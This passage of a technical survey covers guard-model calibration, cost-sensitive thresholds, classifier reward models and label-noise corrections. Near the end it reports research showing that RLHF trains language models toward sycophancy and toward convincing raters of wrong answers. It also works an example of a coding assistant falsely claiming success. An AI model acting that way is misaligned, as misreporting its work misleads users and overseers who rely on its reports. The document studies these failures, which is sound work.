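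*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports such a shift for a guardrail based on text similarity. On the calibration data, the guardrail flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from either of two language models. When the request templates and source formats changed, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. Chance in the calibration sample can't explain this, because zero flags in 192 replies would be very unlikely if the true rate were much above 1.5 per cent.

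If only the proportion of harmful texts changes, a classifier's false-positive rate stays the same, because it depends only on the harmless texts, but the share of alarms that are correct changes. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1 per cent of them phishing. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of phishing with a 1 per cent false-positive rate sends the analysts about 500 legitimate emails and 450 phishing emails a day.

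Conformal calibration sets a threshold from the ranking of known harmless texts. For example, a developer can score 999 harmless texts and use the tenth-highest score as the threshold. A new harmless text is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 1 per cent. This guarantee requires the new harmless texts to come from the same source as the old ones, but it doesn't require accurate probabilities.

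### Costs and thresholds

If missing a harmful text is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag a text when h, the probability that it is harmful, satisfies 19h > 1 − h, or h > 0.05. Song and colleagues call this threshold α. A loss is Fisher consistent for the threshold α if its population minimiser gives a text a positive score when h is above α and a negative score when h is below it.

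The threshold of 0.05 applies to the probability of harm in deployment. If the training data are balanced and 1 per cent of deployed texts are harmful, it corresponds to an uncorrected output of 0.84. A developer who applied 0.05 to the uncorrected output would flag every text with more than about a 0.05 per cent chance of being harmful, as if a miss were 1,881 times as bad as a false alarm. Even the common threshold of 0.5, applied to the uncorrected output, would treat a miss as 99 times as bad.

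Cross-entropy recovers h, so a developer can choose the threshold after training and change it whenever the costs change. Alternatively, the developer can build the costs into the loss, so that the sign of the score gives the decision. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, Scott (2010) worked out when this succeeds.

Let L₁(s) be the loss on a harmful example and L₀(s) the loss on a harmless one. At a score of zero, the expected loss has slope

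h L₁′(0) + (1 − h) L₀′(0).

If both losses are convex, a negative slope at zero means that the minimum lies at a positive score, and a positive slope means that it lies at a negative score. The slope must therefore change sign exactly where h equals α. This gives Scott's condition, which Song and colleagues restate as a test for Fisher consistency at cost α:

L₁′(0) < 0, L₀′(0) > 0 and α L₁′(0) + (1 − α) L₀′(0) = 0.

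The slopes of the ordinary logistic loss are −1/2 and 1/2, so the condition holds only for α = 1/2. Multiplying the loss by 0.95 on harmful examples and by 0.05 on harmless ones changes the slopes to −0.475 and 0.025, which satisfy the condition for α = 0.05.

Scott proves that this kind of weighting moves the threshold from 1/2 to α for any loss that is correct at 1/2, convex or not. The weights multiply each text's odds of being harmful by (1 − α)/α. At α = 0.05 that factor is 19, so a text with odds of 1 to 19 is treated as if its odds were even. Including 19 times as many harmful examples would have the same effect, so a developer must avoid counting the same adjustment twice. If a balanced dataset already contains 99 times too many harmful examples, and a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, harmless examples need 5.2 times the weight of harmful ones.

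Other adjustments to the loss can move the threshold by accident. Scott studies losses of the form φ(s) on harmful examples and βφ(−γs) on harmless ones, where γ scales the score on harmless examples. The derivative condition gives βγ = α/(1 − α), where α is the threshold. With β = 1/19 and γ = 1, the threshold is 0.05. Changing γ to 2 moves it to about 0.095, even though harmful examples are still weighted 19 to 1 over harmless ones.

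### Hinge and focal loss

The unweighted hinge loss recovers only the more likely label, so it works at a threshold of 1/2 but does not work at 0.05. A text with a 40 per cent chance of being harmful gets the same score, −1, as one with a 0.1 per cent chance, and no threshold chosen after training can separate them. Weighting the hinge loss before training solves the problem for one ratio of penalties for the two kinds of error, but a new ratio requires training a new classifier.

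Focal loss modifies cross-entropy and first became popular for detecting objects in images, where most examples are easy. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is now the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example whose correct label has a probability of 0.9 contributes a hundredth of the loss it would under cross-entropy.

*On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal et al., 2020) proves that minimising focal loss always identifies the more likely label but doesn't recover its probability, except in special cases such as an even split. With two classes, the output is too close to 1/2. The table shows the outputs that minimise the loss when γ = 2.

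| True probability, h | Cross-entropy output | Focal output | Hinge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −1 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1 |

A developer who wants to flag texts above 5 per cent should therefore set the threshold on the focal output at 0.25. A threshold of 0.05 would flag every text with more than a 0.03 per cent chance of being harmful. (Scott's derivative condition doesn't cover focal loss, which isn't convex in the score, so one has to find the minimiser directly.)

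Unlike the hinge loss, focal loss preserves enough information to recover h. Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive an exact formula, which for two classes is

h/(1 − h) = [p/(1 − p)] × [φ(1 − p)/φ(p)], where φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v

and p is the output for the harmful class. When γ is 2, multiplying the log-odds of the output by about 2.7 gives nearly the same answer. This is a form of temperature scaling, a common repair that multiplies every score by one constant. It doesn't always work so well. In a simulation with three classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that it left a large gap, while their formula removed almost all of the error.

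The formula assumes that training has reached the population minimiser. In experiments with image classifiers under standard training, it improved the probabilities on one dataset and made them worse on another. Large networks trained on limited data tend to be overconfident, and the underconfidence of focal loss can partly cancel this. Applying the formula removes that benefit. Across 30 further datasets, cross-entropy usually gave better probabilities than uncorrected focal loss.

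### Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard

Developers often build safety classifiers, or guard models, by fine-tuning a language model to write a verdict. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Meta built from its 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The input contains a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and the first word of the output is "safe" or "unsafe". The classifier's score is the probability of that first word. Training normally minimises −log of the correct word's probability, so the loss on the verdict is the cross-entropy.

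An in-house team of experts labelled 13,997 prompts and the same number of responses, marking 48 per cent of the prompts and 53 per cent of the responses as unsafe. If 1 per cent of prompts were harmful in deployment, and the two classes otherwise looked the same as in training, a prompt scored 0.9 would have a probability of about 0.09 of being harmful. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, so the harmless ones may not resemble ordinary requests.

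The developers also removed the violated categories from some training inputs and changed the labels of those examples to "safe", so that the classifier would learn to follow whichever policy it receives. This raised the share of safe examples above that in the original data. It also changed what h means, because the output now estimates the probability that a text violates the listed categories.

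The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the Qwen team's safety classifier, which was trained on more than 1.19 million examples, some with human labels and some synthetic. Several of the team's language models voted on labels for the unlabelled examples, and their votes agreed well with a small set of human labels. The classifier's outputs therefore partly estimate how those models would vote.

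The team found that doubling the ratio of safe to harmful examples in a balanced training set led the classifier to change its label for some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. The Bayes correction predicts this, because doubling the ratio halves the odds of harm and so moves every output between 0.50 and 0.67 below 0.50.

The Qwen team used this effect to create a third label, "controversial". They trained one classifier with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, and gave the new label to texts on which the two disagreed. This method finds texts near the boundary between safe and unsafe, although the report calls the three labels severity levels. A text could be controversial because people disagree about a minor insult, or because it is unlikely to cause harm but the harm would be great.

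Users can treat controversial texts as unsafe, which the report calls strict mode, or as safe, which it calls loose mode. This amounts to choosing between two thresholds, and the better one varies between benchmarks. The report measures performance with F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are harmful. For the 8-billion-parameter version, switching from strict to loose mode raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on another benchmark, Aegis. The reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, which a developer could identify only with labelled texts from the intended setting.

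### Measured calibration of guard models

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the labels it predicts with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group.

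In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 per cent for prompts and 11.4 per cent for responses. The original Llama Guard averaged 28.5 per cent for prompts and 22.7 per cent for responses. In the reliability plots for Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, most predictions had a confidence above 90 per cent.

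In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared newer guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard. They also measured false alarms on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. All figures are percentages. False alarms were measured at a threshold of 0.5, and Qwen3Guard ran in strict mode.

| Guard | Average calibration error | Range across seven datasets | False alarms on PHTest |
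|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 9.5 | 2.5–26.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 12.7 | 3.4–27.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 13.8 | 3.2–26.9 | 19.8 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 10.9 | 2.1–23.8 | 23.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | 8.8 | 1.9–16.0 | 12.1 |

The variation between datasets is larger than between guards. Some of it is unavoidable, because each benchmark has its own mix of harmful and harmless texts and its own labelling policy. A guard perfectly calibrated on a balanced set would look badly overconfident about harm on a set with 1 per cent harmful texts. Only one in twelve texts with an output of 0.9 would be harmful there. PHTest contains no harmful texts. The false-alarm rates apply only to prompts chosen to be difficult, so rates for ordinary requests could be much lower.

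The two studies report errors of 14.5 and 7.7 per cent for Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat, so the way researchers run a guard or compute its error may affect the result as much as the choice of guard. This is another reason to be cautious about small differences between guards.

LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how well the text fits the labels "unsafe" and "safe", and uses the difference in log-likelihood as its score. In the ideal case this score is log(f₁/f₀), to which a developer could add the log-odds of harm for any deployment. Lek and colleagues assume equal class shares and flag a text when the score is above zero.

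The training objective combines cross-entropy on this score with a second loss that rewards accurate likelihoods. Only the cross-entropy's minimiser depends on the proportion of safe and unsafe examples. The two losses are compatible here because the training set contained equal numbers of each. With any other proportion, different scores would minimise them.

Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence, but it can't correct for a change in the class mix. If a guard was trained on a balanced set and 1 per cent of texts in deployment are harmful, an output of 0.5 should become 0.01. Temperature scaling leaves it at 0.5 at any temperature. Correcting for the change requires adding a constant to the log-odds. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested contextual calibration, which does this by subtracting the log-odds that a guard gives to an input with no content. It worked well for prompts, while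 temperature scaling worked better for responses. Contextual calibration removes a bias in the guard but doesn't account for how common harmful texts are in deployment.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a further problem with guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict. In the reasoning guard, 99.8 per cent of the scores were zero or one. When the researchers limited false positives to 1 per cent, this guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts it caught. A guard that outputs only a label had a calibration error of 4.3 per cent, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5 per cent.

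This is probably because the verdict's probability depends on the reasoning before it. Once the guard has written that a request is dangerous, "unsafe" is almost certain to follow, even if another run on the same text would have reached the opposite conclusion. Averaging the verdicts over many runs would give a more graded score but take more computation.

### Classifiers as reward models

Developers can also use a classifier that scores one text at a time as a reward model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proposed splitting each comparison into two examples, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". An ordinary classifier then learns to tell them apart without seeing which responses were compared with each other, and its score serves as the reward.

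For a given response, h is now w, the share of its comparisons that it wins, and cross-entropy gives the response a score of log(w/(1 − w)). The classes are always balanced because every comparison has one winner and one loser. A win rate also exists for any preferences, including cyclic ones. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) relies on this to measure how often a best-of-N response beats an ordinary one without the Bradley–Terry model.

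However, a response's win rate depends on its opponents. Suppose responses A, B, C and E have rewards of 2.2, 1.1, 0 and −1.1, and the Bradley–Terry model holds. Suppose also that 45 per cent of comparisons are between A and B, 10 per cent between B and C, and 45 per cent between C and E.

| Response | Reward | Comparisons won | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 75% | 1.10 |
| B | 1.1 | 34% | −0.66 |
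| C | 0 | 66% | 0.66 |
| E | −1.1 | 25% | −1.10 |

The classifier scores C well above B, although B is better and raters prefer it to C three times out of four. This happens because B is usually compared with the strongest response and C with the weakest. The pairwise logistic loss recovers the correct gap of 1.1 between neighbouring responses from the same data.

If both responses in each pair are independent draws from one distribution, win rates rank the responses correctly under the Bradley–Terry model, as they did for the squared loss, but the gaps between scores can be wrong. When raters compare A, B and C equally often, the classifier scores A 1.55 above B, but the true difference is 1.1. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the right order. This is true for best-of-N sampling but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift.

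Their experiments covered more than 12,000 runs, with six language models, two of Anthropic's preference datasets and several levels of label noise. The researchers used existing reward models in place of human raters. They trained small reward models on fixed text embeddings, used each to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the picks with the existing reward models. The classifiers usually did better than Bradley–Terry reward models, but worse when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

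The classifiers' advantage in these results must come from how the methods learn from limited data, so it doesn't show that the pairwise loss has the wrong target. With unlimited data, both methods would have picked the same responses. The simulated raters chose the better response with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the reward gap and β sets the noise, so the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model at every noise level. The two responses in a standard pair were random draws from the same language model, and in that case the classifier also orders responses correctly. The advantage may not hold for reward models that fine-tune a whole language model.

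Sun and colleagues also compared responses to different prompts, which improved the reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. This changes what the classifier's score means. When responses are compared only within a prompt, a mediocre answer can score highly because the other answers to that prompt are poor, whereas random pairing across all prompts compares every response with the same pool. The stand-in raters could score any answer on a common scale, but people may find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a good proof.

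Later work has kept the comparison or replaced the win-or-lose label with a more informative one. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) links the squared error on numerical ratings of single responses to errors in pairwise predictions. The slope of σ never exceeds 1/4, so if two predicted ratings are each within 0.2 of the truth, the predicted preference probability is within 0.1. A response's rating doesn't depend on which other response it was compared with, but the argument assumes that differences between ratings equal the log-odds of preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a distribution of possible qualities, as distributional preference learning does, and includes the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

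## Labels that are wrong, at random or systematically

Every label so far reported what some rater preferred, even when the choice was partly a matter of chance. But raters also click the wrong button, misread answers and rush. Suppose such slips reverse a fixed share ε of all labels, where ε is below one half and the same for every pair. A response that raters truly prefer with probability η then wins this share of the labels:

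(1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η) = (1 − 2ε)η + ε.

If 10 per cent of labels are flipped at random, a true preference of 75 per cent appears in the data as 70 per cent, and one of 90 per cent appears as 82 per cent. Replacing a fifth of the labels with coin tosses would have the same effect. In general, a flip rate ε below one half multiplies a preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2ε, which weakens the preference but never reverses it. A loss that orders a single pair correctly with clean labels therefore still does so, but it underestimates the reward gap.

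### What random flips do to scores

Suppose responses A, B and C again have rewards of 2.2, 1.1 and 0, and 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random. A then beats B in 70 per cent of labels, B beats C in 70 per cent, and A beats C in 82 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A over C should equal the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs, but here they are 1.52 and the sum is 1.69. No set of scores can therefore reproduce all three percentages, even though the raters' true preferences follow the model exactly. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, minimising the logistic loss gives neighbouring responses scores that differ by 0.80 instead of 1.10.

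Random label flips shrink large preference gaps the most. If 10 per cent of labels are flipped, a preference of 55 per cent keeps 80 per cent of its log-odds, while a preference of 99 per cent keeps only 46 per cent, because no response can be preferred in more than 90 per cent of the labels.

This uneven shrinkage can put scores in the wrong order, as the squared loss did when raters compared only A with B, B with C, and C with D, which has a reward of 3.3. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the two gaps between A and C add up to 0.81, while the single large gap between D and C shrinks to 0.78, so the logistic loss also scores A above D, although D is better. This can't happen if raters compare all pairs equally often, because the scores then have the same order as the average win rates, and flips change every average win rate by the same formula.

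### Removing flips at a known rate

If the developer knows ε, a different loss can undo the flips. Let L(u) be the ordinary loss when the chosen response scores u above the rejected one, so a reversed label would cost L(−u). We want a new loss M whose average over flips equals the loss on the true label, whichever response the rater truly prefers:

(1 − ε)M(u) + εM(−u) = L(u) and (1 − ε)M(−u) + εM(u) = L(−u).

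Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, gives

M(u) = [(1 − ε)L(u) − εL(−u)] / (1 − 2ε).

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this method for classifiers in 2013, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied it to preference data. M has the same expected value on flipped labels as L has on clean ones, so the two have the same population minimiser. This holds for any loss L and any set of scores the network can represent.

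For the logistic loss, L(−u) = L(u) + u, so the corrected loss simplifies to L(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε). With 10 per cent of labels flipped, this is the ordinary loss minus u/8. The extra term pulls the scores towards every label equally, whether the label is right or wrong, which helps on balance because most labels are right. But the pull does not weaken as the gap between the scores widens, so if more than 90 per cent of the labels collected for a pair agree, widening the gap in their favour lowers the loss without limit. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which extends the correction to more than two classes, also notes that the corrected loss can be negative.

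Safety classifiers need two flip rates, because labellers may miss harmful texts more often than they condemn harmless ones. Let ρ₁ be the share of harmful texts labelled harmless and ρ₀ the share of harmless texts labelled harmful. Natarajan and colleagues' general formula, as *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) restates it, replaces the loss on a harmful label with

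[(1 − ρ₀)L₁ − ρ₁L₀] / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

where L₁ and L₀ are the ordinary losses for harmful and harmless labels. The loss on a harmless label swaps the two roles. Suppose labellers miss 20 per cent of harmful texts and wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless ones. A text with a true probability of harm of 60 per cent then gets a harmful label only 48.8 per cent of the time. Without the correction, a classifier with a threshold of one half would let it through.

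Another approach is to include the flips in the model's predictions. The reward model still computes σ(u), but the loss compares the labels with (1 − ε)σ(u) + εσ(−u), the probability of the label after flips. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train reward models this way in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. Their loss equals the negative logarithm of that probability, apart from a constant. Its minimiser is correct, since the predicted and observed label frequencies match exactly when σ(u) = η. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected the same loss as biased because its expected value differs from that of the clean loss.

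The two corrections differ in how much influence they give to labels that the model confidently contradicts. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, such a label has the most influence under the Wang loss when the model scores the chosen response 1.1 below the other, and its influence falls towards zero as the gap widens. This stops a few wrong labels from dominating training. However, the loss is no longer convex, so a model that starts out confidently wrong may learn little from correct labels.

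Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds to the distortion from flipped labels, even with unlimited data. Its loss, (1 − ε)L(u) + εL(−u), has the same effect on average as flipping each label again with probability ε. If the flip rate and ε are both 10 per cent, the flips reduce a true preference of 75 per cent to 70, and smoothing reduces it further to 66. Smoothing may still help with limited data by preventing extreme scores.

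### When the flip rate is wrong

Suppose the true flip rate is 10 per cent but the developer assumes another value. On a single pair, either correction then recovers the following probabilities:

| Assumed flip rate | True preference 75% | True preference 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| 5% | 72.2% | 85.6% |
| 10% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| 15% | 78.6% | 95.7% |
| 20% | 83.3% | No finite gap |

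The last entry has no finite gap because an 82 per cent win rate is impossible if 20 per cent of labels are flipped. When A, B and C are compared equally often, minimising M with an assumed flip rate of 20 per cent puts neighbouring responses 2.03 apart instead of 1.10. In reinforcement learning, this wider spacing has nearly the same effect as halving the penalty on drift.

Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does not harm their loss, and they recommend setting it high. Their proof assumes that, without flips, raters would always choose the better response. The right score gap is then infinite for every pair, so an overestimate can't make the gap too large. With true preferences of 75 and 90 per cent, the right gaps are finite, and overestimating the flip rate makes the learned gaps too large.

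The flip rate is also hard to estimate. A win rate of 70 per cent could come from a true preference of 70 per cent with no flips, 75 per cent with 10 per cent flips, or 90 per cent with 25 per cent flips. In the example with A, B and C, only a flip rate of 10 per cent makes the log-odds add up, so a developer who was certain of the Bradley–Terry model could work out the rate. But any other departure from the model would distort the estimate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues instead tried four rates on Anthropic's dialogue data and kept the one that best predicted held-out labels, which was 10 per cent. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that methods based on estimated flip rates can be brittle for reward models.

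Published estimates of label errors don't establish how many labels are mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite error rates of 20 to 40 per cent for real preference data. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 per cent of the labels in a held-out sample of 8,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. If raters preferred one response 75 per cent of the time in every pair, a perfect reward model would disagree with 25 per cent of labels even if no rater had made a mistake.

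Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much accuracy is lost by correcting for flipped labels when there are none. In simulations where a response's score was a weighted sum of its features and no labels were flipped, the relative error of the estimated weights was 0.162 for the ordinary logistic loss and 0.445 for the loss M.

With 10 to 40 per cent of labels flipped at random, M reduced the average relative error from 0.632 to 0.406. But the angle between the true and estimated weights, which reflects how well the model ranks responses, averaged 0.383 with either loss. This agrees with the algebra, since random flips mainly shrink the gaps and correcting for them mainly restores the original size.

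Even a perfect correction can't replace the information lost when labels are flipped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that their error bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) when a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, so reaching the same bound as with clean labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels. That is about 1.6 times as many with 10 per cent flipped, 6 times with 30 per cent and 25 times with 40 per cent.

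### Robust methods in practice

In the first experiments with M, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2 continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They flipped 40 per cent of 10,000 preference labels, trained reward models and then applied reinforcement learning. The average true reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with M, compared with 0.99 with clean labels. The setup favoured M, because the researchers knew the flip rate and had discarded pairs with nearly equal rewards.

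Wang and colleagues tested reward models on real dialogue and summarisation data with added label flips. They used each reward model to pick the best of 20 sampled responses, and GPT-5 compared the picks with the language model's default outputs. For summaries with 40 per cent added flips and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the picks won 69.1 per cent of comparisons when the reward model was trained with the ordinary loss, 68.6 per cent with M and 77.5 per cent with Wang and colleagues' own loss.

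Best-of-20 sampling uses only the order of the scores, and random label flips rarely change that order in the population. The improvement therefore probably comes from how the loss behaves with limited data, such as its resistance to memorising wrong labels. The researchers' loss also did better without added flips, with a win rate of 82.8 per cent against 79.4 per cent.

More recent methods try to find the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues give each label a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means trust it, 1/2 means ignore it and 0 means reverse it. A penalty keeps the weight at 1 unless the model's prediction clearly contradicts the label. PLC-DPO instead uses a fixed formula to estimate the chance that each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

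Luo and colleagues compared these methods by using each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model directly on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons. The table gives each model's win rate against one trained on the original labels with the ordinary loss, as judged by a separate reward model.

| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic loss | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
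| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Loss M with the added flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Luo and colleagues' weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The last two methods barely lose anything as flips increase, but finding the flips can't be the whole explanation. Both also beat the ordinary loss with no added flips. When Luo and colleagues examined the final models, they found that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet it did as well as their own method, whose corrections were about twice as concentrated on flips. (PLC-DPO's developers report better detection from a measure accumulated over training. With 20 per cent flips, it gave flipped labels an average flip probability of 0.47 and the others 0.20.)

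Having only one label per pair limits how well any method can find flips. Suppose raters truly prefer A to B 75 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of labels are flipped. B then wins 30 per cent of all labels, 22.5 per cent through honest choices and 7.5 per cent through flips. If a model that knew the true preference exactly rejected every label for B, it would be wrong about three quarters of them. If the true preference were 99 per cent, with the same flip rate, 92 per cent of the labels for B would be flips. Luo and colleagues prove that no method can identify every flip in a large dataset if a fixed share of pairs have moderate score gaps. Discarding every label that a good model contradicts would mostly remove honest minority choices and make the model overconfident.

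### Majority votes

Training on the majority vote of several raters can put a majority favourite first, and it also reduces the effect of mistakes. If raters choose the better response 70 per cent of the time, a vote of five reduces the error rate from 30 to about 16 per cent. Voting helps least when raters are nearly split. If they choose the better response 55 per cent of the time, a vote of five reduces the error rate only from 45 to 41 per cent.

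Majority voting removes the effect of random flips on the order of two responses but distorts the preference probability. Suppose the true preference for one response is 75 per cent and 10 per cent of labels are flipped. A single label then favours that response only 70 per cent of the time, but a majority vote of five favours it 84 per cent of the time, which overstates the preference. A reward model trained on these votes would score the two responses 1.64 apart instead of 1.10. A developer who knows that every vote had five raters could recover the 70 per cent, but with 25 raters the majority favours the preferred response 98 per cent of the time, and it becomes hard to tell a moderate preference from a strong one.

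Keeping all five labels avoids this distortion. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares training on every label with training on majority votes, for a linear classifier with m labels per example. If the model of how labellers choose is correct, the variance of the estimated direction falls as 1/m with every label, but only as 1/√m with majority votes. With majority votes, the scores also grow in proportion to √m, so using 16 labellers instead of four roughly doubles them.

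If the model of the labellers is wrong, the method based on votes has the advantage instead. Extra labels then stop reducing the variance of the method that uses them all, while the method based on votes keeps improving at the same rate. The analysis assumes that all labellers share one underlying classifier and differ only in how carefully they apply it, so it doesn't cover labellers who want different things.

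Cheng and Duchi prove more generally that, as the number of votes per example grows, majority voting makes almost any reasonable loss consistent for the most likely label, even one that fails on single labels. For example, the convex loss with a kink at zero described earlier gives two responses equal scores whenever the probability that raters prefer one of them is between one third and two thirds. If raters prefer one response 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of five raters favours it 68 per cent of the time, which is just outside that range, so the loss ranks the pair correctly when trained on the majority votes.

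The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of votes. In one case Cheng and Duchi work through, with no assumption about how clear the labels are, the guarantee still allows an accuracy shortfall of about four percentage points with 65,536 votes per example. They describe these bounds as conservative, and far fewer votes are enough when most examples have a clear majority.

### Errors that follow the response

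Voting and corrections for random flips both assume that raters are right more often than not about every pair. This can fail when the chance of an error depends on the response. Suppose a concise answer is better than a long one with probability 0.6, but raters tend to mistake length for quality. They wrongly reject the concise answer in 25 per cent of the cases where it is better and wrongly choose it in 5 per cent of the cases where it is worse. It then wins

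0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 47 per cent

of the labels, and the reward model ranks the long answer first. More data only confirms the wrong order. The concise answer wins 44 per cent of votes among five raters, 27 per cent among 101 and 3 per cent among 1,001.

Correcting for random flips makes this worse too. Raters are wrong 17 per cent of the time on average, and a developer who used that figure in M would recover a preference of 45 per cent, which is further from the true 60 per cent than the uncorrected 47 per cent. Using the two separate error rates, 25 and 5 per cent, recovers the true preference: (0.47 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.25 − 0.05) = 0.60.

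Wang and colleagues argue that their loss also handles flip rates that vary between examples, as long as the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest true one. This again relies on raters always preferring the better response apart from flips. If they did, error rates below one half could never reverse a majority. Here the error rates are only 25 and 5 per cent, but the majority still reverses because the true preference is only 60 per cent.

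In Luo and colleagues' simulations, label flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference damaged the ranking itself. The angle error was 0.591 for the ordinary loss, 0.592 for M and 0.566 for their own method, compared with 0.153 for training on the correct labels. Their method starts from an ordinary fit and treats labels that contradict it as suspect, so it can't easily recover if the fit has learned the bias. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested another robust method with length-dependent flips and reports that it was more accurate than competing methods at every flip rate. But the researchers added those flips themselves, so the test doesn't show how often people make such mistakes.

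### Length, agreement and hidden flaws

Several studies have looked for such errors in real preference data and in models trained on it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) examined reinforcement learning in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer responses. Using length alone as the reward reproduced most of the measured improvement over the starting model. These results show that a language model can earn much of its reward by writing longer responses without improving them in other ways, but they don't prove that the raters were wrong, because a longer answer can be more complete.

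Agreement with the user is harder to defend as a sign of quality. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used a language model to describe how the two responses in each comparison differed, and a regression to find which differences predicted the raters' choices. Responses that matched the user's views were more likely to win, other things being equal. Both people and reward models also sometimes rated a well-written response that endorsed a user's mistake above one that corrected it. In such cases the label may accurately record the rater's preference, since people often enjoy agreement, but it is wrong about which response serves the user better.

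Raters can also be careful and unbiased but unable to check the answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts and solutions to programming problems. After reinforcement learning, the language model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

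This can happen with sensible raters. Suppose they read a coding assistant's report but can't run the code. Working code is worth 2 units, broken code with an honest warning is worth 1, and broken code described as working is worth −3. If 90 per cent of reports claiming success are true, such a report is worth 1.5 units on average, so raters are right to prefer it to a warning.

The reward model learns this preference, and reinforcement learning then makes claims of success more common, including false ones. Once fewer than 80 per cent are true, a warning is worth more than a claim of success. Raters who still trust the claims would keep choosing them, so new labels wouldn't reveal the change. More careful raters wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information they need.

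### Why the loss cannot supply what is missing

The concise answer would also win 47 per cent of labels if it were better only 47 per cent of the time and raters made no errors. The same labels therefore fit two cases with different correct orders, so no loss can produce the correct order in both. The same problem arises with anonymous labels from raters who disagree.

Checking how well the model fits may not reveal the problem. If raters choose as if the long answer were worth 0.53 units more than it is, the concise answer wins 47 per cent of labels. If they add a similar length bonus to every response, their choices exactly follow a Bradley–Terry model whose scores include the bonus. The reward model then fits perfectly, recovers these biased scores and predicts new labels from the same raters as well as any model could.

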